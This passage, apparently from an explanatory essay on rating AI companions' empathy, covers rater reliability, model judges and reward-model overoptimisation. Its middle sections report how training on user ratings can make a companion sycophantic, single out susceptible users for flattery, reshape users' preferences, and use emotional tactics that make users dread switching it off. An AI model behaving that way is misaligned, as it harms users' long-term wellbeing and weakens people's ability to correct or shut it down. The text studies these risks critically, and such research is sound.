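Experts agreed most about behaviour they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding, which they had to infer. Agreement of 0.60 on whether a reply would make someone feel understood looks like an exception, but the experts may have answered that question with their overall opinion of the reply. Eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions had a variance inflation factor above 10, which means that the other questions together predicted more than 90% of the variation in answers to each of the eight. Asking separately about feeling seen, affirmed and accepted therefore added very little. All three Empathetic Dialogues questions overlapped just as heavily.

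The model had an easier comparison than the experts, so its 0.60 doesn't show that it is a better judge. Each expert was compared with one other expert, while the model was compared with the median of all three, which is less noisy. If pairs of experts agree at 0.58 and use the scale with similar spreads, a fourth expert of the same quality should agree with the average of the other three at about 0.67. The model's score is fairly close to that, and two other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed similarly. When the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026, Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) said the models performed "almost as well as human experts". That is about right for the median agreement but wrong for dismissive replies, where the model agreed with the experts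 at only 0.17. It would therefore be little help to a developer trying to find conversations in which a companion had been dismissive.

Crowdworkers rated more generously than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treats a particular person's trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one marked it as validating, one as encouraging elaboration, one as demonstrating understanding and one as dismissive. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers give credit for good intentions. Crowdworkers were also more generous than experts after an hour's training. Those who rated the EPITOME conversations had received this training, and they found strong signs of understanding in 50% of conversations, while experts found them in 20%.

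Laypeople can be stricter raters than experts. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Information quality, readability, and empathy of AI-generated public mental health information*, had psychiatrists and non-medical volunteers rate the empathy of eight chatbots' answers to 48 questions about mental health. The psychiatrists rated 54.2% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's answers as highly empathic, and the volunteers only 27.1%. The groups also disagreed about which chatbot was most empathic, with the volunteers preferring DeepSeek-V3. Only two volunteers rated the answers, with a third to settle disputes, so the lower figure may reflect two strict people. The result is still a reason to check how generous a panel is before comparing its scores with another panel's.

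### What trained observers achieve

Researchers in counselling have been rating recorded sessions since the 1940s, and their results for empathy are similar to those of Kumar and colleagues. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) used 200 twenty-minute sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Trained raters gave each counsellor an overall empathy score from 1 to 7. The ICC was 0.60, which Xiao and colleagues say is in the range of previous studies. Weighted kappa with squared weights is nearly the same quantity as an ICC, so the two can be compared. A reliability of 0.60 limits the rating's correlation with any later outcome to 0.77.

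Agreement improved to a kappa of 0.74 when the researchers only asked whether empathy was high or low. This division was easy because the high group averaged 5.90 and the low group 2.16, so few sessions were near the boundary. A companion's replies might mostly fall in the middle, and dividing them in two would then lose information without improving agreement.

Observers rate more reliably when they rate a specific behaviour. In the study by Jurkiewicz and colleagues, trained coders watched students try to help each other with a stressful problem. The coders agreed well on how often the helper suggested another way of looking at the situation (ICC 0.75) and how often the helper discouraged the other person from showing emotion (ICC 0.78). They agreed so poorly on whether the helper accepted the other person's emotions that the researchers dropped that rating. Even for the two behaviours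 they rated well, the coders' scores correlated with the helpers' own accounts at only about 0.4.

In *Empathy, Challenge, and Psychophysiological Activation in Therapist–Client Interaction*, Voutilainen, Henttonen and colleagues (2018) had coders judge each of a therapist's remarks in relation to what the client had just said. They acknowledge that this makes reliable coding harder, but it lets coders interpret the exchange as the participants would. A rule such as "count the questions" is easier to apply reliably, but it gives an AI companion the same credit for a perceptive question as for one the user has already answered.

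### What averaging raters can and cannot fix

If one rater is unreliable, researchers can average several. When the raters' errors are independent and one rater has a reliability of ρ, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

This is the same formula as for alpha, with raters in place of statements. If one rater has a reliability of 0.35, which is too low to be much use, eight raters together have a reliability of 8 × 0.35 / (1 + 7 × 0.35) = 2.8/3.45, or about 0.81.

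Averaging several raters' scores improves reliability because their individual errors partly cancel. Suppose the variance of one rater's scores is 100, of which 35 is common to all raters and 65 is individual. Averaging eight raters keeps the 35 and reduces the 65 to about 8, so the reliability is 35/43, or about 0.81. But the common variance includes errors the raters share. If 20 of the 35 reflects how supportive the replies are and 15 reflects a shared liking for flattery, only 46% of the average's variance concerns support. Adding more raters could bring the reliability close to 1 but could never raise that share above 57%.

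The number of raters needed also depends on the question. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) asked 94 American adults to rate a language model's replies to distressed Reddit posts. The scheme distinguished soothing the poster, reframing the situation and endorsing the poster's view of events or of other people. The ICC for a single lay rater was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. By the formula above, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take about 10 lay raters per reply for soothing and about 46 for endorsing.

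Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging crowdworkers' ratings doesn't close the gap with experts. Their evidence is limited, because the Lend an Ear conversations had a median of only three crowdworkers each. If one crowdworker's ratings have a reliability of 0.2, the average of three has a reliability of only 0.43. Larger panels might agree better with experts about which replies are best, but would still score replies too generously if crowdworkers share the same leniency.

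None of this helps measure how one user felt about one conversation. A developer can average the ratings of 500 users to compare two versions of a companion, but that average doesn't make Nadia's rating of 88 more reliable. Not all disagreement between users is error, since one may welcome questions that another finds intrusive.

### Language models as judges

A model can rate thousands of conversations at little cost, whereas Xiao and colleagues report that coding 20 minutes of counselling by hand can take 85 minutes, including training. Most of the tests published in 2026 suggest that models rate conversations reasonably well. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between GPT-4o's empathy scores and averaged human ratings. Chi and colleagues used two models from different developers, Qwen 3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which had written the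 replies. The models' kappas with the average of two clinically trained raters were between 0.63 and 0.72. This test is more relevant to AI companions than Kumar and colleagues' study, in which people had written all the supportive replies, but it covers only the first reply to each post.

For endorsement, the two trained raters agreed with a kappa of only 0.40 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.64), while the models agreed with the raters' average at 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues point out that the models didn't necessarily outperform the people, because an average of two raters is less noisy than either one. They also deliberately included replies with a wide range of endorsement scores, which was sensible because endorsement is less common than soothing. But kappa tends to be higher when cases vary more, so the models might agree less with experts on ordinary conversations.

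The two models agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.78, more closely than either agreed with the trained raters, so they may share some tendencies that the raters don't have. If so, a panel of several models would agree well but could still be wrong, which is the same problem that the shared liking for flattery causes.

Raw agreement rates can overstate how reliable a judge is. In *MindTailor* (2026), three models compared a personalised support system with its rivals, and pairs of models gave the same verdict (win, loss or tie) in 66% to 76% of cases. Leaving out ties raised this to between 82% and 91%. But two judges who independently picked verdicts at random, each favouring the new system 80% of the time, the rival 10% and neither 10%, would still agree in 66% of cases. Without the proportion of wins, a reader can't tell how much of the agreement is chance.

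The choice of statistic can matter as much as the raters. Kumar and colleagues also calculated F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For the question about feeling accepted, the F1 between one expert and the crowd was 16.4 when their ratings had to match exactly on a seven-point scale. When the researchers divided the scale into "low" and "high", the F1 for the same ratings ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cutoff.

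### Ceilings, halos and drift

A ceiling effect occurs when most scores are near the top of the scale, leaving little room to distinguish good conversations from excellent ones. Suh and colleagues analysed 672 conversations with a language model, and 604 of them had user ratings in the top two of five categories for empathy. Jurkiewicz and colleagues found an average responsiveness score of 4.10 out of 5 between strangers who had just met. A close friend could not score much higher, though most people would expect a large difference.

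Ceiling effects also make agreement look worse. *ES-MemEval* (2026), a test of long-term emotional-support agents, compared a model's ratings with people's for two versions of the same system. For one version, the ratings matched exactly in 70% of cases and kappa was 0.57. For the other, they matched in 86.7% of cases, but kappa was only 0.19 because nearly all the human ratings were high.

Two raters can agree on most conversations and still have a low kappa if nearly all the scores are the same. For example, suppose each rater gives 28 of 30 conversations a 5 and the other two a 4, but they pick different conversations for the 4s. They agree on 26 of the 30, or 86.7%. Chance alone would produce 87.6% agreement, so kappa is −0.07. The raters may still be competent, and they might agree well if some of the conversations were bad. A low kappa in such a sample therefore doesn't show whether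 they can tell good conversations from bad ones.

A model judge can give a system top scores when human raters don't. In *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, a model judge gave a GPT model between 4.97 and 5 out of 5 on all seven qualities it rated, including empathy and the patient's sense of security. Crowdworkers did not give the same system perfect scores. A developer who used that judge would have concluded that the system needed no improvement on these qualities.

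A wider scale sometimes reduces ceiling effects, as do labels that reserve the top score for something exceptional. Comparing two replies directly also avoids the ceiling, because a rater can prefer one of two very good replies. Chi and colleagues instead had their judges first record whether a behaviour was present, then rate its strength from 1 to 4. This separates failures to notice a behaviour from disagreements about its strength.

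A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression influences answers that ought to be separate. If Nadia is delighted that the companion remembered her Sunday visits, she may also rate its advice as sensible. A halo effect could explain the overlap between the Perceived Empathy questions, and the similar answers about connection, awareness and understanding in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. These patterns don't prove a halo effect, because a companion that understands somebody well may really create more connection too.

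Questions about specific behaviours seem less vulnerable to a judge's overall opinion of a reply. In the ratings by Chi and colleagues' model judges, endorsing was almost unrelated to soothing (a correlation of 0.04) and to reframing (−0.10). A judge that just rated each reply as good or bad overall would have produced larger correlations. Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment that changed only the companion's advice, kept its warmth the same, and tested whether ratings of warmth changed.

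Drift is a gradual change in how somebody uses a scale. Xiao and colleagues note that trained coders tend to become less reliable after their initial training. Users can drift too. In the first week, a user may judge the companion by what they expect of a computer. By the fourth, they may expect it to remember everything, and give 70 to a chat they would once have given 90. The scores would then fall even though the companion hadn't got worse.

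Researchers can detect drift by mixing previously rated conversations in with new ones. If the old conversations get different scores than before, raters are using the scale differently. The same check is useful with model judges, because a company may update a model between one month's ratings and the next. Keeping the same model version and instructions removes that source of drift, but not the random variation between runs.

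### How much information is in a dial recording

Moment-by-moment ratings seem to offer a great deal of data. Twenty minutes of dial positions, averaged over two-second periods, give 600 points. But feelings change slowly, and so does a hand on a dial, so each point is very similar to the one before. The correlation between each point and the next is called the lag-one autocorrelation, r. If the similarity fades steadily with time, the number of independent observations that would estimate the average equally well is roughly

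n × (1 − r) / (1 + r).

When the correlation r between successive dial readings is 0.98, 600 readings carry about as much information as six independent ones (600 × 0.02/1.98). Recording the dial ten times a second would add thousands of readings but almost no information.

The same problem affects correlations between a user's recording and an observer's. The effective number of points is about n × (1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the recordings' autocorrelations. If both are 0.98, 600 points are equivalent to about 12 independent ones. The correlation must then be about 0.58 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, rather than the 0.08 that would be enough with 600 independent points. A researcher who forgot about autocorrelation could easily report that an observer had followed a user's feelings when both recordings had merely drifted upwards during the conversation.

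The best remedy is to record more people. One correlation from each of 100 users gives 100 separate results, even if each user moved the dial slowly. A single user's recording can show where a conversation went wrong, but it can't support precise statistics.

### Can anyone but the user say whether they felt understood?

The argument for relying on users is that feeling understood is an experience only the user has, so nobody else can overrule their report of it. If a user says she felt understood, an expert who finds the companion's replies shallow hasn't shown that she is mistaken.

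In the data that Suh and colleagues collected, GPT-4o's empathy ratings correlated with users' own at only 0.369. GPT-4o chose the correct one of five categories for 48.7% of conversations, but labelling every conversation "very good" would have been correct for 46.7%. Prediction was difficult partly because users' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, leaving little variation to predict, and partly because users judged the replies by expectations they never stated in the conversation. For instance, people who were better at rethinking their own problems wanted less empathy when they brought a personal or work issue to the AI.

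Experts may be even further from the user's view than ordinary readers. For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who received the support. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients at a median kappa of 0.33, and experts at only 0.11. The researchers warn that recipients and crowdworkers may simply both have rated generously, perhaps out of politeness. Because differences in generosity lower kappa, two lenient groups can score higher than a lenient group and a strict one, even if neither pair agrees about which replies were best.

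Better reading of emotions would only partly solve this. *Reading between the lines* (2026) reports that language models match or exceed people at inferring feelings from text. That could help a judge work out how Nadia feels about her father, but she may never write down how she feels about the companion's reply. Physical measurements can't yet fill that gap. Voutilainen and colleagues cite research in which clients who perceived more empathy had skin-conductance changes that followed their therapist's more closely. An AI companion has no skin conductance to compare with the user's, and studies of the client's arousal alone have linked empathy to both increases and decreases in arousal.

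Users are the authority on how a chat felt, but their ratings can still be unreliable. Nadia may remember only the end of the chat, give everything 88, or be too polite to mark a friendly companion down. A third party can't correct her memory of how she felt, but asking her to rate a replay of the chat could show how much her answer depends on when she gives it.

The argument also covers only the feeling, so it doesn't make Nadia the best judge of whether the companion endorsed a doubtful account of her father. Third-party ratings add most on that question. Chi and colleagues generated three kinds of reply to each post: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Model judges found that the friend replies endorsed the poster's interpretation of events more often than the therapist replies, by 13 percentage points. Lay raters found the three kinds about equally helpful,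 with averages of 2.73 for no special instructions, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist on a 0 to 4 scale. Even when lay raters were asked to look for endorsement, a majority noticed it in only 18 of the 30 cases that both trained raters had marked.

Those lay raters were reading about other people's troubles. Someone in the middle of a quarrel might be better at noticing that a companion has simply taken their side, or might be worse because they already believe they are right. We can't tell which from this study, but it does show that replies can get similar helpfulness ratings while doing different things.

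Users can also benefit from qualities they have trouble noticing. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people coached to exercise by a chatbot struggled to tell more empathic versions from less empathic ones, but still benefited from the greater empathy. The researchers used a model with the instructions from Kumar and colleagues to confirm that the versions differed.

Third parties are also limited, because they usually know only what the user has typed. They can agree that the companion endorsed Nadia's view when it told her she deserved to come first, but they can't tell whether this was warranted, because that depends on what happened in her family. The transcript would look the same whether her father told her brother first because he was afraid of hurting her or because he has always put her last.

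## Why optimising a rating can separate it from what it measures

Users who rate their chats highly may, on average, be the ones whose companion supported them best. But if a developer trains the companion to get higher ratings, its replies change, and that correlation may not hold for the new replies. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975.

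### Support, pleasing and lasting value

Suppose a user's rating of a reply, R, is the sum of two parts:

R = Q + B

Q is real support, such as a useful question or an accurate reading of the problem. B is whatever pleases the user without supporting them, such as an undeserved compliment or a claim to have missed them. Much of what people call warmth belongs in Q. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes empathy, which involves grasping the other person's point of view, from sycophancy. Recognising why Nadia is hurt adds to Q, while treating her hurt as proof that her father prefers her brother adds to B.

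Let the lasting value of the reply be

V = Q − 0.5B

so that a unit of empty pleasing does half as much harm as a unit of support does good. The 0.5 is an invented average. Some compliments do no harm at all, while encouraging Nadia to stay at home could cost her a Christmas with her family. Suppose also that Q and B are independent, that each follows a bell curve around zero, and that var(Q) = 1.

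When a reply gets a high rating, Q and B each account for part of it, in proportion to their variances:

E[Q given R] = R × var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(B))

E[B given R] = R × var(B) / (var(Q) + var(B))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a proof of the formula for Q, and the formula for B follows because the two parts must add up to R. Subtracting half of B from Q gives the expected lasting value:

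E[V given R] = R × (var(Q) − 0.5 var(B)) / (var(Q) + var(B))

One standard deviation of R is √(var(Q) + var(B)). If the rating rises by that much, V changes by

(var(Q) − 0.5 var(B)) / √(var(Q) + var(B)).

| var(B) | Rise in R | Change in Q | Change in B | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 1.73 | +0.58 | +1.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.24 | +0.45 | +1.79 | −0.45 |

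Real support improves in every row. But when var(B) is 4, most of the rise in the rating comes from pleasing, and the harm outweighs the extra support.

A developer can move down this table just by optimising harder. A weak optimiser might have the companion write ten replies and send the one with the highest predicted rating. All ten will probably be polite and sensible, so they differ little in B. A stronger optimiser, such as a long training run, can find replies that the original companion would almost never have written, such as one telling Nadia that nobody else will ever understand her. These replies differ much more in B but may not differ much more in Q, because the companion has limited information about her family, which limits how good its advice can be.

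That last step is an assumption about companions, and the example depends on it. If the variances stayed the same, V would rise or fall in a straight line with R. If var(B) grows from 1 to 2 to 4 over three rounds of training, and each round raises the rating by one standard deviation, R rises by 5.4 in total. V rises to 0.35 in the first round, stays there in the second, and falls to −0.09 in the third, slightly below its level before training.

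The direction of the change doesn't depend on bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a small amount of optimisation, of strength s, changes the average of any property g of the replies by about

s × Cov(g, r),

where r is the reward and the covariance is across the replies that the starting model would write to the same message. With V as the property and R as the reward, the covariance is 1 − 0.5 var(B), the same expression that decides the sign in the table.

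Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then selected the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets of new ones. Agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore also reduce sycophancy, if the people who supplied the judgements preferred corrections.

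### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how far a language model can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human judgements were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to choose between the replies in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

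They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which is zero when the trained model gives every reply the same probability as the starting model, and grows as the two differ. Their formulas use its square root, d. For best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n replies and the reward model picks one, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score is

gold score = d(α − βd).

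For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, it is

gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α measures how fast the score improves at first, and β measures how quickly that improvement is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails when d is very close to zero.

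If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at 1.0 when the reward model chose from about 150 replies. With 22,000 replies, the score would be 0.75, about the same as with six. The reward model would still score its choice from 22,000 replies higher than its choice from 150, so a developer who looked only at predicted scores would see steady improvement.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score. The penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point worked like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

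Later work has confirmed the general shape, but the exact formula is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, but a simple quadratic in d, like the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

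Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean law. They show that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The developer should therefore allow more divergence only in proportion to log M. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak score rose almost linearly with √log M. Progress on that scale is slow: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √log M by only 40%. They haven't yet tested the law on human judgements.

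All these experiments treat the gold score, or a stand-in for it, as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between people's judgements and what they really want. For a companion, the gold score corresponds to R, the rating that a user would actually give. The curves therefore show how predicted ratings separate from real ones, not how real ratings separate from lasting value, as in the example with Q and B. More data and a better reward model help only with the gap between predicted and real ratings.

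### What relationships add

Users normally rate a reply before they have seen its effects, as Nadia did with the advice about Christmas. Someone who asks for a computer program can run it before rating the answer, but advice about a father may take months to prove right or wrong. Unless the user foresees the harm B will do, the rating reflects the full pleasure of B but not the harm.

A developer could ask for the rating a month later, but fewer users would answer, and the companion would have had a month to influence those who did.

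*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a formal model in which a person's way of judging can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores this at −100, but once he believes the theories he scores each further one at +100, so the total over three steps is +100. If the system maximises the scores Bob gives at the time, its best policy over any period longer than two steps is always to show him conspiracy theories.

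Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would remove the incentive to convert him, but it would also make it harder for people to change for the better. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues similarly that a system closely fitted to a whole population's past preferences becomes less suitable as people's circumstances change.

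This matters even if a companion changes only a user's tastes and not their beliefs. Suppose R = Q + wB, where w is how much the user enjoys being pleased, and var(B) = 1. A rise of one standard deviation in R then changes V by (1 − 0.5w)/√(1 + w²). This is +0.35 when w is 1, zero when w is 2, and −0.16 when w is 3. The available replies are the same in all three cases, but choosing the highest-rated ones harms a user who has grown so used to constant praise that w is 3.

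*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in one step. The limits apply to the difference from a baseline, such as how the preferences would have developed with minimal intervention. Nobody can observe that baseline for an individual user, though a randomised trial could estimate it for a group.

The users who are easiest to please can also have a disproportionate influence on training. Suppose flattery raises the ratings of 10% of users by 30 points and lowers everyone else's by 2. Flattering everybody raises the average rating by 1.2 points (3 − 1.8), although 90% of users give lower ratings. A companion that can tell the groups apart would flatter only the 10% and raise the average by 3 points. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reports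 simulations in which models learned to single out susceptible users even when these were only 2% of the population.

Pairwise choices offer some protection, because each choice counts once however strongly the user feels. But if the 10% press the feedback button nine times as often as everyone else, they supply half the data. Users put off by the flattery may also leave and stop contributing data.

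### Social reward hacking and socioaffective alignment

In AI safety research, reward hacking means raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to relationships. It defines social reward hacking as an AI system using social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in a way that serves short-term rewards over the user's long-term psychological wellbeing. The rewards might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because there is then no culprit to look for.

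Kirk and colleagues use the term for flattery and also for emotional tactics that stop a user from ending the relationship. They connect these tactics with corrigibility, the principle that people should be able to modify or shut down an AI system without it resisting. A companion that makes its user dread losing it is harder to switch off, even if it never argues against being deleted.

Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI system to a person's goals while allowing for the influence the system and the person have on each other. Much alignment research assumes that these goals exist before the conversation and stay fixed. In a long relationship, an AI companion may change both what the user wants and how the user judges whether they are getting it.

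Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts between a user's own wants that a developer would have to deal with. A user may want comfort now but also want to get better at handling problems. They may want advice from someone who knows them well but still want to make their own decisions. And they may want a companion who is always available but also want human friends, who aren't always available.

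The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common social reward hacking is. To identify a case under its definition, a researcher would have to show that the relational cues raised the rating and that the user was worse off in the long run. A warm reply and a high rating aren't enough evidence, since both could come from good support.

### Objections

One objection is that feeling understood is good in itself. If a companion makes the night bearable for someone lying awake after a funeral, that is a benefit even if nothing has changed a month later, and counting only lasting effects would leave it out.

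In the example, this objection concerns the coefficient of B. If pleasing is harmless overall, so that V = Q, then a one-standard-deviation rise in R with var(B) = 4 raises V by 0.45 instead of lowering it by 0.45. If each unit of B adds 0.3 to V through momentary pleasure but still subtracts 0.5 through later harm, the net loss is 0.2 per unit, and optimisation does harm only when var(B) exceeds 5. The objection weakens the case against optimising ratings, and could defeat it if the later harm were small. But feeling understood often comes from Q, and a companion can provide that without flattery.

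Moderate optimisation usually helps. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured rise before they fall, and on most of the questions that Shapira and colleagues tested, correcting the user earned a higher reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue on theoretical grounds that stronger optimisation keeps increasing true value if errors in the reward are independent of true value and extreme errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"). The open reward models they examined seemed to meet the second condition.

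Independence is the harder condition for a companion to meet. In the example, R = V + 1.5B, so the error in the rating is 1.5B, and V is lower whenever B is higher. Kwa and colleagues show that if extreme errors are common, a model can earn an enormous reward while barely changing from its starting point and providing no more value. A companion might do this by behaving normally in nearly every chat and declaring its love in a few. A limit on the reward prevents the extreme version of this failure. Ratings from 0 to 100 have such a limit, but the scores of a reward model trained on pairwise choices normally don't.

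In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score, but a companion's developer has only the ratings, which keep rising after V has started to fall. Collecting fresh ratings between rounds of training would help the reward model stay accurate on the new replies, but if users enjoy flattery, they will rate it highly in those rounds too.

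Shapira and colleagues suggest correcting the reward instead, by subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. In the example, subtracting 1.5B from R would leave V. This requires a detector for B, which would miss the same things as any other third-party rater. Shapira and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may produce replies that exploit its mistakes.

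The hardest objection to answer is that overriding users' ratings is paternalistic. Adults can choose their own friends, including flattering ones, and a developer who decides that users are wrong about what is good for them claims a lot of authority. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant has to override either her current request or her earlier one.

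Part of the answer is that when Nadia gives a reply 88, she is reporting how it felt, not asking for every later reply, to her and to thousands of strangers, to be more like it. A developer can leave her rating out of the training data and still let her ask for a companion that always takes her side. Training on her ratings doesn't leave the choice to her either, because the companion may be changing what she will rate highly.

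There may be no neutral alternative. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best policy was to do nothing. A developer could ask users at a calm moment how they want the companion to treat them, then ask again some months later. If a well-informed user asks for flattery both times, nothing in the theory justifies refusing it unless it harms someone else.

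### Predictions

The theory leaves several quantities unknown, such as how much B varies and how harmful it is, but it does make predictions that experiments can test:

- **Stronger optimisation:** As developers train harder on ratings, ratings should keep rising while separate measures of support or wellbeing level off and then fall. If both kept rising together even under strong optimisation, B would have to be rare or harmless.
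- **Drift that developers can predict:** If users already give higher ratings to the more sycophantic of a companion's replies, training on those ratings should make it more sycophantic. If they give them lower ratings, training should have the opposite effect.
- **Who gives the rating:** Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. Companion users are nearly always in this position. An experiment could train one model on users' ratings and another on strangers' ratings of the same replies.
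- **When they give it:** Ratings collected after the consequences are known should favour different replies from ratings collected straight after the chat. If the two sets agree closely, the timing matters little.
- **Changed raters:** After a month with a companion trained on ratings, users should judge a fixed set of recorded replies differently from people randomly assigned to an untrained one, and should be more generous to flattery. They might also want to keep talking to the companion without liking the conversations any more than before.
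- **Unequal effects:** The average rating should rise partly because of large increases among a few users. Separate results for lonely or easily persuaded users could reveal harm that the average hides.

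## Experiments with a single conversation

Training on ratings makes a companion more sycophantic only if people rate sycophantic replies higher. A single conversation is enough to test whether they do. Researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of reply, so any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the replies and not from who received them. Some researchers also ask people afterwards what they believe or intend to do, which can show whether the higher-rated reply also gave better support.

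These experiments usually report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If scores follow bell curves, a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 64% of the time when d is 0.5.

### AI replies, human replies and labels

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) varied who wrote a reply separately from who the recipient thought had written it. People felt more heard when an AI had written the reply, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. The AI was better than the human writers at detecting emotions. It also focused on emotional support rather than practical suggestions, and such suggestions may do less to make someone feel heard.

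When replies are honestly labelled, the gain in feeling heard from AI authorship and the loss from the AI label can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports that in this experiment, honestly labelled AI and human replies made people feel about equally heard. This comparison is the relevant one for companions, since their users generally know that they are talking to a program.

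Studies that ask only about the text are more favourable to AI. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review in which all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average of 0.54 on a measure almost identical to d. But people rate the same text lower when they think a machine produced it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice more empathic when it was labelled as written by a human than when it was labelled as written by an AI (d = 0.27) or by a human working with an AI (d = 0.26). The label didn't affect how easy they found the advice to understand, so they weren't simply rating everything lower.

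People may not want the reply they rate highest. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, point out that most earlier studies assigned people to a human or an AI and never let them choose. When people could choose, they preferred empathy from a human, so a developer who had only the ratings would have predicted the wrong choice. One possible reason for the preference is that people think AI can't feel, care or invest in a relationship, which are the qualities that make support effective (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026).

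### A well-liked template

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for what well-rated AI replies have in common. They defined ten "tactics" that readers can identify in a text, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating their feelings, giving advice and asking a question. Three language models and paid writers with a background in psychology then replied to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Independent raters rated the models' replies as more empathic than the writers' (d between 0.37 and 0.45). Length doesn't explain the difference, because the writers averaged 234 words per reply and none of the models averaged more.

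Most of the models' replies followed the same sequence. They opened with paraphrase and validation, sometimes with sympathy or encouragement, and then alternated advice and information with more paraphrase and reassurance. For example, a reply to Nadia might begin, "I'm so sorry. It sounds as though hearing the news after your brother really hurt, and anyone would feel that way," and then suggest how she could raise it with her father.

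The sequence fitted 83% to 90% of each model's replies, and 40% of the human ones. The researchers had found the sequence by studying these same replies, so they tested it again on three newer models and 1,000 Reddit posts. It fitted 60% to 83% of the newer models' replies but only 6% of the top-rated human comments. Reddit users described an experience of their own in 68% of their comments, which the models in the first sample never did.

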